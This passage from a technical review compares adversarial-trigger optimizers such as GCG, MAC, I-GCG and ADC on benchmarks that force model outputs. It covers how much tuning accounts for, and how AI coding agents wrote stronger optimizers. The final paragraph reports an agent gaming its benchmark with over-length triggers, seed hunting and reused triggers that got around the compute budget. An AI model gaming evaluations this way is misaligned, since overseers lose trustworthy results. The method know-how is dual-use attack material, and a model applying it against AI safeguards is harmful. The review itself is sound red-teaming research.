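Ben-Tov and Sharif took most of the settings from the original papers and did not tune them for each model. MAC differs from GCG both in using momentum and in testing 256 candidates per step instead of 512, so either could explain its better rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif also added MAC's momentum to PAL, which helps separate the two explanations. The resulting optimizer, McPAL, had a mean rank of 3.26 on language models, compared with 3.49 for PAL. This gap is well below the critical difference of 1.60 for 15 optimizers. Momentum thus added little to PAL, consistent with the tiny benefit seen in earlier tests on GCG.

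The three leading gradient methods rank higher the smaller their batch size, from PAL with 128 candidates to GCG with 512. Perhaps GCG tests too many candidates before each change to the trigger. Running GCG with 128 would take little compute to test this, and would also show how much of PAL's lead comes from its other differences from GCG.

The beam searches were at a disadvantage because they stopped after using less than a tenth of the budget. Repeated runs could use the rest. *Claudini*, the source of the second benchmark, tested this by rerunning BEAST until the budget ran out and keeping the best trigger. BEAST still came near the bottom of the table, although the task was hard for a method that favours likely text.

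### Forcing random tokens

*Claudini* compares 33 existing methods on a benchmark where the optimizer must find a 15-token trigger that makes the model produce ten random tokens. Random tokens are a harder target than the opening of an ordinary reply, in which each word makes the next more likely. The methods were run on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with a limit of 10^17 FLOPs per run. Because the inputs are so short, this limit allows about 550 standard GCG steps on a 7B model.

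GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 over the five models. The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten tokens, but the reported numbers only make sense as averages per token. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 gives a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 for the string, and even the worst method in the table averaged less than 18. At a loss of 4.43 per token, each token has a typical probability of about 1.2%, and the whole string has a probability of less than one in 10^19.

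Much better triggers exist, such as one that contains the ten target tokens and uses the other five to tell the model to repeat them. An AI agent in the study, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed this within eight attempts and put the target into the starting trigger. The resulting loss on held-out targets for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The researchers excluded this solution from the main comparison because it avoids the search they wanted to test.

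GCG's high loss is therefore a failure of the search, since the model and the length limit both allow a good trigger. A repeating trigger is probably hard to reach by replacing tokens because many of its parts must be present together. The instruction has little effect until the target tokens are there, and a random starting trigger almost never contains even one of them. In an ordinary robustness test, people can easily mistake this kind of failure for evidence that the model is robust.

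The task suits some methods better than others. To compare the search algorithms alone, the researchers removed or replaced many of the parts designed to overcome refusals, such as judge models. The GCG version of REINFORCE, which had done so well when a judge scored the replies, instead received a reward for each generated token that matched the target. It ended with a loss of 15.73, probably because random targets are so unlikely that sampled replies almost never match any of their tokens.

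In both benchmarks, MAC does better than GCG, and PEZ, GBDA and BEAST do worse. Their results seem to conflict on the ideas behind PAL. GCG++, a gradient method from the same paper as PAL, had an average loss of 6.83 on random targets, much worse than GCG's. GCG++ and PAL aren't identical, and the settings and implementations may differ too, but the result is a reason not to assume that PAL would lead on every task.

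### How much tuning accounts for

*Claudini* also tuned the settings of 25 existing methods. Optuna, a program that chooses the next settings to try from the results of earlier ones, ran 100 trials per method on Qwen2.5 7B. *Claudini* then evaluated the best 12 tuned methods on held-out targets for all five models. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the 3.23 reached by the best successor with its original settings.

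A paper that compared this successor with untuned GCG could report a large improvement, even though tuning GCG would have achieved nearly the same result. Comparing the untuned successor with tuned GCG would be unfair to the successor. The fairest comparison is between methods that have had the same tuning.

| Optimizer | Original settings | Tuned settings | Lead over GCG, both original | Lead over GCG, both tuned |
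|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | – | – |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| I-GCG with LSGM only | 3.23 | 2.97 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 | 3.68 | 0.67 | −0.42 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 | 1.17 | −0.20 |

(LSGM weakens part of the gradient as it passes back through the model. The I-GCG in this table is not the method described earlier, which changes several tokens at once and appears here as MC-GCG.)

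I-GCG and MAC kept most of their lead after tuning, so some of the progress since GCG is real. The leads of the other four shrank greatly or disappeared. Differences in loss of a few tenths mean little, because the loss typically varied by 1 or 2 from run to run. Adapting TAO and AttnGCG or running them on an unfamiliar task may also have hurt them more than the other methods.

Tuning on one model doesn't always help on another. It improved GCG on all five models, but it improved ADC, a relaxation method, on Qwen (from 8.62 to 5.24) and made it much worse on Llama 2 (from 6.63 to 10.89). Tuning each method separately on each model might therefore produce a different ranking. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new optimizer either compare it with tuned baselines or tune it the same way as the baselines.

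### Optimizers written by coding agents

The same researchers asked AI coding agents to write better optimizers. An agent could read the code and results of all 33 existing methods. It wrote a new optimizer, ran it under the fixed budget, checked the loss and tried again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments this way, first on Qwen2.5 7B, then on Llama 2 7B and then on Gemma 7B. The table compares v82, one of its two best optimizers, with existing methods on held-out targets.

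| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | v82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

v82's average loss is clearly lower than that of any existing method, and its improvement on Llama 3 is impressive because the agent never worked with that model. But v82 was not the best optimizer on every model. Untuned GCG did slightly better on Llama 2, on which the agent had spent 44 of its experiments, and untuned ADC did far better on Gemma 2 2B, with a loss of 0.27.

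The comparison with tuning is also somewhat uneven. Optuna ran 2,500 trials in total, many more than the agent, but it could only change a method's settings and used only one model, while the agent could rewrite the algorithm and worked with three. Optuna's settings soon overfitted, with the loss continuing to fall on the targets used for tuning but not on others. Some of the agent's advantage on the other models could come from using more models during development.

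#### Recombination and the library of earlier methods

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods. Claude's first attempt combined GCG with restarts, momentum and several other published techniques, and reached a loss of 5.24 on the development targets. It then switched to combining ADC with the LSGM gradient scaling from I-GCG, and tuning this combination reduced the loss to 0.54. Merging two of its ADC variants and tuning the result led to v82. The few ideas the researchers considered new were mostly ways to escape local minima, such as randomly replacing some tokens after a long period without progress.

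Another agent, running on the open model Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination of ADC and LSGM. Its best version had a loss of 0.24 on held-out targets for Qwen2.5 7B, about as good as v82. The researchers suspect that the combination may be a local optimum for this task, which the agents found easily and then had trouble improving on. But without the repeated target, GPT-5.5 reached only 2.10, slightly better than the 2.45 of a tuned I-GCG variant, and GLM 5.1 reached 3.64.

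To find out how much the agents' results depended on existing work, the researchers repeated the experiment with only GCG as a starting point. The table shows the lowest loss on the development targets.

| Agent | With the library | With only GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse, even though they could still search the internet. Claude found Probe Sampling online, a published way to speed up GCG by filtering candidates with a small surrogate model, and downloaded such a model. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The published ideas alone may not explain the gap, because the library also contained working code and the results of every method, so the agents knew which ones to build on. The paper also reports only one run per agent in each condition, so the results might not repeat, but both gaps are large and in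 the same direction.

Agents can also lower the loss without improving the optimizer. In a run on another task, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using triggers longer than the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. It also started each optimizer run from the best trigger of the previous one, which gets around the compute budget because the earlier computation isn't counted. The loss on the development target fell sharply, but the changes did not help on held-out targets. A benchmark with a fixed budget therefore has to control the starting trigger, the trigger length and the seeds as well as the FLOPs.
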